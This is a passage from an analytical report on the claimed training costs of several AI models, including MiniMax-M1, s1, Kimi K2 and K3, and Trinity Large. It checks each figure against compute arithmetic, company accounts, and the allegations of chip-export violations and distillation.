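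Three full weeks on 512 chips come to 258,000 GPU-hours, so MiniMax's reported cost works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour. At exactly $2, the same amount would pay for 21.8 days. The figure is "consistent", but the test is weak because it only compares a total with a rounded duration and a normal market price. The cost is also 1.8 times that of R1's stages, although MiniMax presented it as a sign of unusual efficiency.

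MiniMax credits the saving to two techniques. The first reduces the computation needed for attention, which normally grows with the square of the passage length and becomes a burden when a model writes tens of thousands of tokens. In seven of every eight layers, M1 uses lightning attention, a form in which computation grows only in proportion to length. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter as much computation as R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

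The second technique is a training method called CISPO. Earlier methods ignore a token in an update if its probability has already changed too much. MiniMax found that this discarded rare words such as "However" and "Wait", where a chain of reasoning often changes direction. CISPO keeps such tokens but limits their influence. In a test on another model, Qwen2.5-32B, it matched a rival method called DAPO in half the training steps. The $534,700 covers neither this experiment nor the work of finding a numerical mismatch that at first stopped M1 from improving.

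MiniMax did far more expensive work before the three weeks. It started from its own earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, which has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. It continued pre-training on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 percent of them from science, code, books and reasoning material, and then fine-tuned the model on long worked answers. The continued pre-training alone takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion), which is 63 percent of the compute for V3's entire pre-training.

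At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, this would take 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $3.3 million. Using Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price, the cost would be between $2.5 million and $12 million. Even the lowest estimate is more than four times the advertised figure, and none of them includes the original training of MiniMax-Text-01. MiniMax disclosed the order of the stages and said plainly that the price was for reinforcement learning, but readers have to work out the cost of the other stages themselves.

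### s1: 1,000 examples and seven GPU-hours

Training a model directly on another model's worked answers, without reinforcement learning, costs even less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest version of this that would produce a strong reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

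Most of the work went into choosing the examples:

1. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and a solution for each.
2. They removed faulty entries, which left 51,581.
3. They dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
4. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the questions by field, and drew from 50 fields with a preference for long chains of reasoning.

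A model trained on 1,000 random examples from the same collection solved 36.7 percent of AIME 2024, against 50 percent for s1, which was trained on selected examples. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 percent and took 394 GPU-hours. The $14 excludes the cost of the 59,000 Gemini answers, the screening by three other models and the training runs that showed which selection worked.

The researchers also used a method they call budget forcing to control how long s1 reasons. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait". The model then keeps reasoning and sometimes finds its own mistake. The table compares s1 with other 32-billion-parameter models and with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

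| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | not known | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Sky-T1, trained on outputs of the open model QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B, trained on outputs of R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
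| DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | not known | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

s1 scores much higher than Qwen, but smaller differences are less reliable because AIME has only 30 problems. Budget forcing raised the score from 15 correct answers to 17. The claim that s1 beats o1-preview by "up to 27%" is a relative gain on AIME, or about four problems. On the science questions, s1 trails o1-preview by 14 points. Budget forcing stops helping after the software has added "Wait" about six times, and the model can then fall into repetitive loops.

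An automated grader judged only 53.6 percent of Gemini's solutions in the final set correct, yet training on them still worked. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data already contained a lot of reasoning and that the 1,000 examples activated an existing ability. If they are right, the money spent on Qwen produced most of s1's skill. Pre-training a dense model of 32 billion parameters takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. At the per-chip speed of V3 and Llama 3.1, each trillion tokens costs about $310,000, some 22,000 times the price of the fine-tuning, and pre-training uses many trillions.

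The $14 figure is consistent with the disclosed hours. It is by far the easiest of the three claims to confirm, because the researchers published the weights, training examples and code, so anyone with 16 suitable chips can repeat the run in half an hour.

### How far cheap post-training reaches

The results depend heavily on which model's answers a team trains on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, describes s1.1, a successor to s1 in which the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, and which they consider the better model. DeepSeek tried both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on R1's examples, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. Reinforcement learning alone reached 47 percent on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning on 800,000 examples reached 72.6 percent. A team with a small model thus gains more from imitating R1 than from repeating its training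 method, provided that somebody has already paid for R1. This advantage also helps explain why a company might keep its models' reasoning secret, as Epoch AI suggested of OpenAI.

Cheap post-training helps most where a program can check the answer. It helps much less with factual knowledge, because reasoning for longer does not supply facts the base model never learned. R1 doubled V3's score on AIME, but on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score rose only from 24.9 to 30.1 percent, and on the Chinese version it fell from 68 to 63.7 percent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, some of them with s1's method of adding "Wait" up to 12 times, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with factual questions.

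R1 also improved only modestly at software engineering, from 42 to 49.2 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributes this to doing little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking a code repair takes so long. R1's last stage cost little partly because DeepSeek chose problems that are quick to grade.

Shortening the model's answers can also lower training costs, since most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested this on three small open models by capping their answers at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens during training, less than they usually needed for AIME problems. The models became more accurate within the cap, but afterwards they gained less from reasoning for longer, and that gain is much of the reason for building a reasoning model.

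| Claim | Stage priced | Base model inherited | Outside outputs used | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, $294,000 | Reinforcement learning and creation of fine-tuning data | DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million | None on purpose, according to DeepSeek; OpenAI answers in V3's web data | Consistent |
| MiniMax-M1, $534,700 | Reinforcement learning | MiniMax-Text-01, plus 7.5 trillion further tokens worth roughly $3.3 million | Origin of the fine-tuning examples unclear | Consistent |
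| s1, about $14 | Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at least $310,000 per trillion tokens | Gemini's reasoning for every example; Claude for sorting and grading | Consistent, and easy to confirm |

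## MiniMax and Z.ai: what company accounts show about total spending

MiniMax put the cost of M1's reinforcement learning at $534,700. That is 0.3 percent of the $179.9 million the company spent on cloud computing for training in the twelve months to September 2025, during which it released M1. The total became public because MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which develops the open-weight GLM models, listed there in the same month.

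These accounts are better evidence than a technical report, whose writers choose which costs to count and don't need an outsider's approval. A prospectus follows international accounting standards and includes a report on the accounts by outside accountants. Under Hong Kong law, investors can sue a company's directors over false statements in a prospectus, and prosecutors can bring charges. MiniMax's research spending up to September 2025 is therefore graded "confirmed".

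The accountants check how much the company spent, but not what the computing was used for. MiniMax decides which cloud bills count as research and which count as the cost of serving customers. Booking a bill as research leaves gross profit higher, so a company about to list has a reason to shift costs there, although there is no evidence that MiniMax did.

### Spending by year

The largest item in MiniMax's research budget is cloud services for training, which MiniMax defines as model training, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. MiniMax lists computing for customers separately, at $38 million in the first nine months of 2025. The company has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, so the cloud bills cover nearly all its computing.

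| Year | MiniMax: all research and development | MiniMax: cloud services for training | Z.ai: all research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.6 million | $4.1 million | 84 million yuan ($12 million) |
| 2023 | $70.0 million | $47.2 million | 529 million yuan ($73 million) |
| 2024 | $189.0 million | $140.6 million | 2,195 million yuan ($305 million) |
| 2025 | $252.8 million | $142.4 million (January to September) | 3,180 million yuan ($442 million) |

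The dollar amounts for Z.ai assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's total for 2025 comes from its annual results, as published in the Malaysian newspaper Kosmo, and Z.ai's comes from CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The other MiniMax figures come from a draft prospectus, and the nine-month training figure matches the one Epoch AI took from the final version.

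Z.ai's spending totals include staff costs. Epoch AI puts Z.ai's spending on research computing at $183 million for the first half of 2025. Z.ai also owns and leases some hardware, but it does not state in its prospectus how much of that cost belongs to research.

MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to its unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Z.ai plans to raise 15 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion, through a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). The listing would probably lead to another prospectus.

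### How much went to the final runs

The accounts do not separate final training runs from other research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the split from outside:

1. They took the latest twelve months of spending in the prospectuses, which ended in September 2025 for MiniMax and in June 2025 for Z.ai.
2. They listed the models each company released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because developers pay for a model before it comes out. For MiniMax, that meant every model released in 2025.
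3. They took each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database. They included post-training and counted a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.
4. They converted the operations into dollars with the standard cost formula, using the 16-bit peak speed of the H800 for every model except MiniMax-M2, which MiniMax trained in FP8.
5. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation, a price and any undisclosed compute figures at random from plausible ranges.
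6. They divided the cost of the final runs by the company's research computing bill.

For example, M1's continued pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 23 percent utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour, the middle of the ranges, that converts to 2.5 million GPU-hours and $5.4 million, or 3 percent of MiniMax's bill.

Denain and Wu's central estimates are that final training runs for all the models together made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. MiniMax's final runs would then have cost about $41 million of the $179.9 million. The $179.9 million comes from the company's accounts, but the $41 million is an outside estimate that depends on what MiniMax disclosed about its models.

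In its supporting figures, the published analysis wrongly gives MiniMax's research computing as $141 million, which is the bill for calendar 2024 rather than for the twelve months in step 1. The percentage itself seems to use the larger, twelve-month bill. Leaving out MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers the share by 10.4 points. That is $18.7 million of the twelve-month bill, close to the $18 million that Denain and Wu estimate for Hailuo 02, but only $14.7 million of the 2024 bill.

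Their $216 million figure for Z.ai may contain the same mistake. Subtracting Epoch AI's $183 million for the first half of 2025 would leave $33 million for the second half of 2024, when Z.ai's whole research budget was about $186 million. If the $216 million is too low, Z.ai's true share is below 12.3 percent.

### The assumptions that move the result

Hailuo 02 affects the estimate of MiniMax's share most. MiniMax disclosed too little to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu gave its cost a 90 percent range of $5 million to $51 million. With the other models held at their central estimates, MiniMax's share would be 15 percent at the bottom of that range and 41 percent at the top.

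Denain and Wu defend their central estimate, about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute, by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of revenue. But revenue is a loose guide to training costs. MiniMax's chat app Talkie brought in slightly more than Hailuo, mostly from advertising.

Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is too low for the remaining models, because the bill still includes the research behind Hailuo. If that research took up a third of the bill, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the remaining models' share would be about 18 percent.

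Utilisation and price make the cost of the final runs uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction. Denain and Wu use the same sampled values for every model because they reason that these conditions depend on the market and the period, so errors do not cancel out between models. The article's main text gives a utilisation range of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, while its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. Using the appendix's range would roughly triple the cost of that stage, but for M1 even three times the advertised $534,700 would add less than one percentage point to MiniMax's share.

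The one-quarter delay is also a judgement call. Comparing the 2025 models with spending in calendar 2024 raises MiniMax's share to 29 percent. None of these changes alone brings the final runs to half of the spending.

### The comparison with OpenAI

The corresponding share for OpenAI in 2024, 9.6 percent of about $5 billion, rests on much weaker evidence. OpenAI had not published a prospectus, so the total is also an estimate, and the company does not disclose the parameter and token counts needed to calculate the cost of its final runs directly. Epoch AI gives its best estimates a factor-of-3 margin, so OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 3 to 29 percent, and the shares for both Chinese companies fall within that range. The comparison supports the claim that final runs are a minority of research computing, but the OpenAI estimate is too imprecise to rank the three companies.

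That limits what the figures can show about catching up. A follower should be able to skip some experiments by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' outputs, leaving a larger share of its spending for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share does not fit, and MiniMax's share is higher than the other two only if the guess about Hailuo is right. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

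Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes more narrowly that the two companies still had to pay for experiments even though they borrowed ideas. This conclusion doesn't require a ranking, but it counts the rest of the spending as experiments, when some of it paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released.

### What a published final run implies

Dividing the published cost of a final run by one of these shares gives a rough total for the developer's research computing. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million serves as the example:

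| Share taken from | Final runs as a share of research computing | Multiplier | Implied total for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 | $25 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 | $45 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 10.4 | $58 million |

These totals exclude staff costs. MiniMax's entire research and development budget for the twelve months was $230.6 million, or 5.7 times the estimated cost of its final runs. At that ratio, V3's total would be about $32 million.

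Nathan Lambert's estimate of V3's pre-training experiments, made a year before the two companies listed, implies a total of $17 million to $28 million. The MiniMax multiplier gives a figure within that range, and the other two give higher figures. DeepSeek may differ from all three companies, so the multipliers are a starting point when nothing else is known about a developer.

The MiniMax multiplier works only on a figure that covers the whole final training run, including pre-training. Applying it to R1's $294,000 gives $1.3 million, less than a quarter of the cost of training its base model, V3. The right starting point for R1 is $5.87 million, which includes the cost of training V3.

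### Charging shared research to one model

Attributing the full $179.9 million in research spending to M1 would be wrong, because many experiments serve several models. MiniMax develops text, video and speech models, and a better training method found in one year can still be useful in the next.

The multipliers do not do that. They compare all of a company's final runs with all of its research computing, which amounts to this rule:

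Cost charged to a model = cost of its final run ÷ final runs' share of research computing

Each model carries research costs in proportion to the size of its own run, and the charges add up to the company's bill. The rule is convenient, but it assumes that a model with twice the training compute needed twice the research. A small model with a new design may have needed more experiments than a large one with a familiar design. Hailuo 02, at an estimated $18 million for its final run, shows how much the choice of rule matters:

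| How to divide the other $139 million of MiniMax's bill | Cost charged to Hailuo 02 |
|---|---|
| Charge none of it to Hailuo | $18 million |
| Divide it by revenue | $64 million |
| Divide it by the size of the final runs | $80 million |
| Charge all of it to Hailuo | $157 million |

An outsider cannot tell from the accounts which of the middle two is better. They would need to know which experiments MiniMax would have skipped without Hailuo 02 to work out what the model added to its costs, but the published breakdown does not divide research spending by model.

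Some purposes don't require a breakdown of training spending. An investor, for example, can compare the total with revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million and spent $142.4 million on cloud services for training.

The objection is strongest on timing. If this year's experiments mainly benefit next year's models, a fast-growing company's research spending will look too high for the models it has just released. MiniMax's training bill tripled between 2023 and 2024, so some of its spending probably belongs to later models. Moving those costs to a later year makes the current models look cheaper, but the company still has to pay them before it knows which experiments will prove useful.

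## Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3: an unsourced figure and disputed inputs

The $4.6 million widely quoted as the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking came from one unnamed person, whereas MiniMax and Z.ai had to let outside accountants examine their spending. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released this open-weight reasoning model on 6 November 2025. CNBC reported the figure the same day, "according to a source familiar with the matter". The blog survival8 (2025) reproduced the article, and Willison quoted the passage, including CNBC's statement that it could not verify this figure or DeepSeek's.

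The figure spread quickly. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reported that the figure had added to the model's popularity and that Moonshot had not commented on it. Zhang (2025), in the Chinese outlet TMTPost, called it a rumour.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied on 11 November in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes him as saying the figure "is not an official number". He added that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments". He did not call the figure wrong or offer another one in those remarks.

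### What $4.6 million would pay for

K2 Thinking is a variant of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 1 trillion parameters for K2, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Under the standard formula, K2's estimated pre-training compute is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 9 percent less than V3's.

Moonshot's staff said on Reddit that they use H800s, the same chips as DeepSeek. The table applies the ranges that Denain and Wu chose for Chinese developers, with utilisation measured against the chip's 16-bit peak:

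| Utilisation | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of K2's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | $3.6 million |
| 35% | $2.00 | $4.8 million |
| 23% | $2.12 | $7.7 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | $16.7 million |

The reported $4.6 million is close to the second row. At $2 an hour, it pays for 2.3 million GPU-hours, and each chip would have to average about 359 trillion operations per second, compared with 343 trillion for V3. Moonshot also reports that K2's pre-training had no loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can force a team to repeat part of a run. A cost near $4.6 million is therefore plausible for K2's pre-training.

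The match is weak evidence that CNBC's source had inside knowledge. K2's parameter and token counts had been public since July 2025, and DeepSeek had made $2 an hour the customary price. Anyone could have combined these to get a number close to $4.6 million.

It is also unclear which training the source meant. If the $4.6 million covers K2's pre-training, little or nothing is left for turning K2 into a reasoning model. K2's post-training included large-scale synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments, and K2 Thinking needed more post-training after that. The source may instead have meant only the extra work on K2 Thinking. In that case, the figure would be almost nine times what MiniMax paid for M1's reinforcement learning, which is high but possible for a model that learns to carry out hundreds of steps with software tools, and K2 and K2 Thinking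 together would have cost more than $9 million.

The $4.6 million figure is "consistent" as a price for K2's pre-training but only "asserted" as the full cost of K2 Thinking, because nobody has said which stages it includes. Yang's remark about experiments fits the pattern in MiniMax's accounts. If Moonshot divided its spending as MiniMax did, a $4.6 million final run would imply about $20 million of research computing.

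### Kimi K3 has no published price

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights and a 47-page technical report at the end of the month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot ranks it just behind the best closed models. Unlike K2 Thinking, K3 has no training cost figure to check, not even an unofficial one.

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives no training cost, token count or number of chips. It mentions Nvidia's H200 and L20 chips only as hardware on which K3 wrote or tested code. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives none of the three figures either. The newsletter articles *Kimi K3*, from arxiviq, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from genaiassembling, go through the whole report. They include details as small as the number of layers (93) but none of the three figures, though the report itself may contain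 them.

Moonshot published the model's code and some of its training software. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company described how it collected the training data but did not release the data.

The report did establish that the model has 104.2 billion active parameters. At launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an estimate of 50 billion. A compute estimate based on that figure would have been less than half the correct value.

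Based on K3's known active parameter count, each trillion tokens of pre-training takes about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. On H800s running as fast as DeepSeek's, that would take 506,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.0 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, pre-training cost about $16 million. If it used 45 trillion, the number Thinking Machines Lab reports for Inkling, pre-training cost about $46 million. K3 therefore probably cost several times as much to pre-train as K2, unless Moonshot used far fewer tokens.

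Post-training may have added much more. Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a single model to imitate all nine. During training and evaluation it created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which a model can run code without affecting anything else. By comparison, DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run produced 5.3 million answers. Sandboxes and answers are different units, but K3's post-training was clearly substantial.

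### The 2.5-fold efficiency claim

In place of a cost, Moonshot published a ratio. It says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, meaning that its training recipe gets more improvement out of the same amount of compute. One way to express this is:

Efficiency gain = compute the old recipe needs for a given loss ÷ compute the new recipe needs for the same loss

Developers usually measure such a gain by training small models with each recipe at several compute budgets. For each recipe, they plot a curve of loss (the model's average error in predicting text) against compute. If the old recipe needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 4 × 10²¹, the gain is 2.5. According to arxiviq, Moonshot's number comes from such curves.

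The claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain does not mean that K3 was cheaper to train than K2. K3 uses 3.2 times as many active parameters, so it needs 3.2 times the compute to train on the same number of tokens. With the 2.5-fold gain, K3 would then be as good as a K2-style model trained with 8 times K2's compute.

A 2.5-fold gain in a year is believable because it lies between the older estimate of 1.68 a year and Amodei's guess of 4. Moonshot has also published evidence for part of the gain. K3 lets each layer draw on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, a technique called Attention Residuals. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this feature matched an ordinary one while using 20 percent less training compute, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. That is a factor of 1.25, so if the gains multiply, the other changes must account for a factor of 2.

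One of those changes is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four attention layers. It keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token, instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. An experimental Moonshot model with this design generated text up to 6 times faster at a context length of a million tokens. That reduces the cost of running the model on very long texts, but it does not translate directly into cheaper training.

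Moonshot's descriptions also differ on where the 2.5 comes from. The launch post and the abstract credit the new architecture and better training methods and data. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, mentions only the architecture. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the gain, because Moonshot has published the architecture but not the data. If half the gain came from better data, a developer who adopted the published architecture would get much less than 2.5.

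Outsiders cannot check the claimed ratio using only the released models. K2 and K3 differ in size, data and post-training, and each provides only one point on one of the two curves the claim compares. Outsiders would also need the small baseline runs behind both curves, including each run's compute and final loss and the text used to measure the loss. A comparison on long passages would favour K3, because K2's attention needs much more compute on them.

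Repeating the experiment would not be expensive, but nobody outside Moonshot has the two data mixtures. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 8,100 GPU-hours at V3's speed, or $16,000, and most runs in such a series are smaller. The gain might also differ at K3's full scale, which is about a thousand times larger than that run, and only a full-scale run of the old recipe could test that. The 2.5 figure is "asserted" until Moonshot releases the baselines.

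### The dispute over chips

On 22 July 2026, six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of relying on US technology it had no right to use. He made one allegation about chips and another about distillation.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US does not allow companies to sell to Chinese firms. US officials had already been looking into whether Chinese companies were getting such chips through subsidiaries abroad.

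The headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) goes further than Kratsios's post. He claimed to know that Moonshot had access to the chips, but he only inferred what it used them for. The passages about chips that news reports quoted do not link them to K3's training.

Moonshot could have used the GB300 servers to answer customers' questions rather than to train K3. According to SemiAnalysis, as cited in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, K3 is too large for a standard eight-chip server of the previous Blackwell type, even with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each. SemiAnalysis lists GB300 systems among the machines that can hold it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 chips, and it was so short of computing power after the launch that it paused new subscriptions. Using GB300 servers this way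 would still be a problem under the export rules, but it would have no bearing on how K3 was trained.

Kratsios published no shipping records, invoices or data-centre logs with the post. Access through another country is still plausible. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said when K3 came out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. Moonshot's public account dates from November 2025, when an executive said the company had trained K2 Thinking on H800s and that US rivals "outnumbered" it in advanced chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025). That account predates K3 by eight months, so it neither supports nor refutes the accusation.

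Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the day after the post. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Huang's position on policy does not show whether Moonshot had GB300s. The allegation about chips is "asserted".

### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

The second allegation was that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, describes as Anthropic's most powerful model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes Kratsios's post at length. He wrote, "We have information" that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale, and that it switched between methods of access to avoid detection.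 He accepted distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that Washington was also threatening sanctions.

Kratsios did not publish the information. The main public objection was about timing. Anthropic had opened Fable to the public on 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch, and ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) noted doubts that anyone could distil it on a large scale so quickly. NDTV quoted a pseudonymous commentator who claimed, also without giving evidence, that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May.

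Some people had Fable before July. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government had temporarily placed export controls on it after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Even 15 days would be enough for some kinds of distillation, since fine-tuning s1 took less than half an hour. But pre-training K3 on as many tokens as K2 would have taken 160 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's, so Fable's answers can hardly have played a part in most of it. Fable could have influenced the later stages of training, and older US models could have contributed for much longer. The timing objection therefore weakens the claim about Fable but not the broader claim about a distillation platform.

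Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, objected on different grounds, writing that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". That is compatible with Moonshot having done some distillation. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who said he had no inside information, placed the accusation in a wider dispute. The US had announced that it reserved the right to act against distilled models and had then named one. Moonshot had not answered the allegation when these reports appeared, and ASCII.jp found no comment from Anthropic either.

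### Accusations by competitors

According to Fortune, Anthropic had also accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of illicit distillation. In MiniMax's case, it counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI researchers had suspected DeepSeek of the same thing in January 2025, and DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning.

A company that serves a model can see which accounts send it requests, how many they send and whether the requests look like an attempt to collect training data. Anthropic is therefore well placed to know that someone collected 13 million exchanges, and somewhat less well placed to identify who did. It cannot see whether the other company trained on the answers, used them to grade another model, as Claude was used for s1, or never used them. Without the logs, outsiders cannot check who collected the exchanges or how they were used.

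The published weights do little to resolve the dispute over training data, because a model that writes like Claude may have picked up Claude's answers from public web pages, as DeepSeek-V3 did with answers from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have money at stake, because both sell access to closed models, and free weights of nearly the same quality put pressure on their prices. Their reputation with investors also suffers less if a company of about 300 people caught up through theft than if it did so through good research. The Decoder made a similar point about Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who has sharply criticised open-weight models. This commercial motive is a reason to ask for the logs, but it does not make the accusations false, and Anthropic's count of exchanges is more specific than anything the White House released.

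### What a low cost would then mean

Undisclosed chips would change a cost figure less than one might expect. If a chip ran three times as fast as an H800 and cost three times as much to rent, the same training run would take a third of the GPU-hours and cost the same. With the same number of chips, it would finish in 53 days instead of 160.

Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued after K3's launch that a small laboratory "can compress the compute needed to make a frontier model", because scarcity had forced Moonshot to be inventive. That argument depends on chips having been scarce. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s, the model is stronger evidence that companies can get around export controls, and weaker evidence that the controls fail to hold back companies that obey them.

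Distillation has a larger effect, because it moves part of the cost to someone else. If each of MiniMax's 13 million alleged exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, the whole collection would have cost $390,000 at $15 per million tokens, Moonshot's price for K3's output. The company that built the teacher model paid far more to develop it. Even under the European Commission's counting rules, that expense would not appear in the total for the distilled model's developer.

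Even if Moonshot had used Claude's answers to train K2 Thinking, the $4.6 million figure would barely change, because it matches the cost of pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens and distillation mostly replaces later work. But the figure would account for less of the model's ability. The same problem would apply to any training cost Moonshot might publish for K3. The cost of K3's nine teacher models is somewhere in Moonshot's computing bills if they learned only from the company's own reinforcement learning, but if they learned partly from Fable, a competitor without access to Fable could not repeat the result at Moonshot's cost.

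## Trinity Large, Olmo 3 and Puro-2B: how much disclosure an outside check needs

Three smaller developers disclosed more about their training runs than Moonshot did about Kimi K3. The US start-up Arcee AI disclosed the size and length of Trinity Large's training run and the total cost of the whole project. The research institute Ai2 published the data, code and checkpoints for Olmo 3. A group at Tsinghua University did the same for Puro-2B, a model so small that repeating its training would cost about $7,000.

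### Trinity Large: $20 million for four models

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips over 33 days, for roughly $20 million, and released it under Apache 2.0. (The hosting company behind Vultr's *Trinity Large Thinking* lists a different licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for the reasoning version.)

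The run comes to 1.62 million GPU-hours. If the $20 million paid only for those hours, each cost $12.33, which is suspiciously high. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) found the H200, an older and slower chip, for $4.00 an hour on a public rental platform.

Arcee said it had spent $20 million "all in" on four models in six months, a total that covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes the passage in full. The Decoder attributed the same figure to a single model when the reasoning version came out, although Arcee had announced the total with an earlier preview. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, calls the $20 million a budget.

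The accounts also differ on how much of Arcee's money this was. The Decoder says it was about half of the company's venture capital. Mint reports that Arcee had raised $50 million, which makes the share 40 percent. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Interconnects that the company had committed 65 to 70 percent of its capital. He may have meant the cash it had left, since Mint writes that Arcee bet much of its remaining cash.

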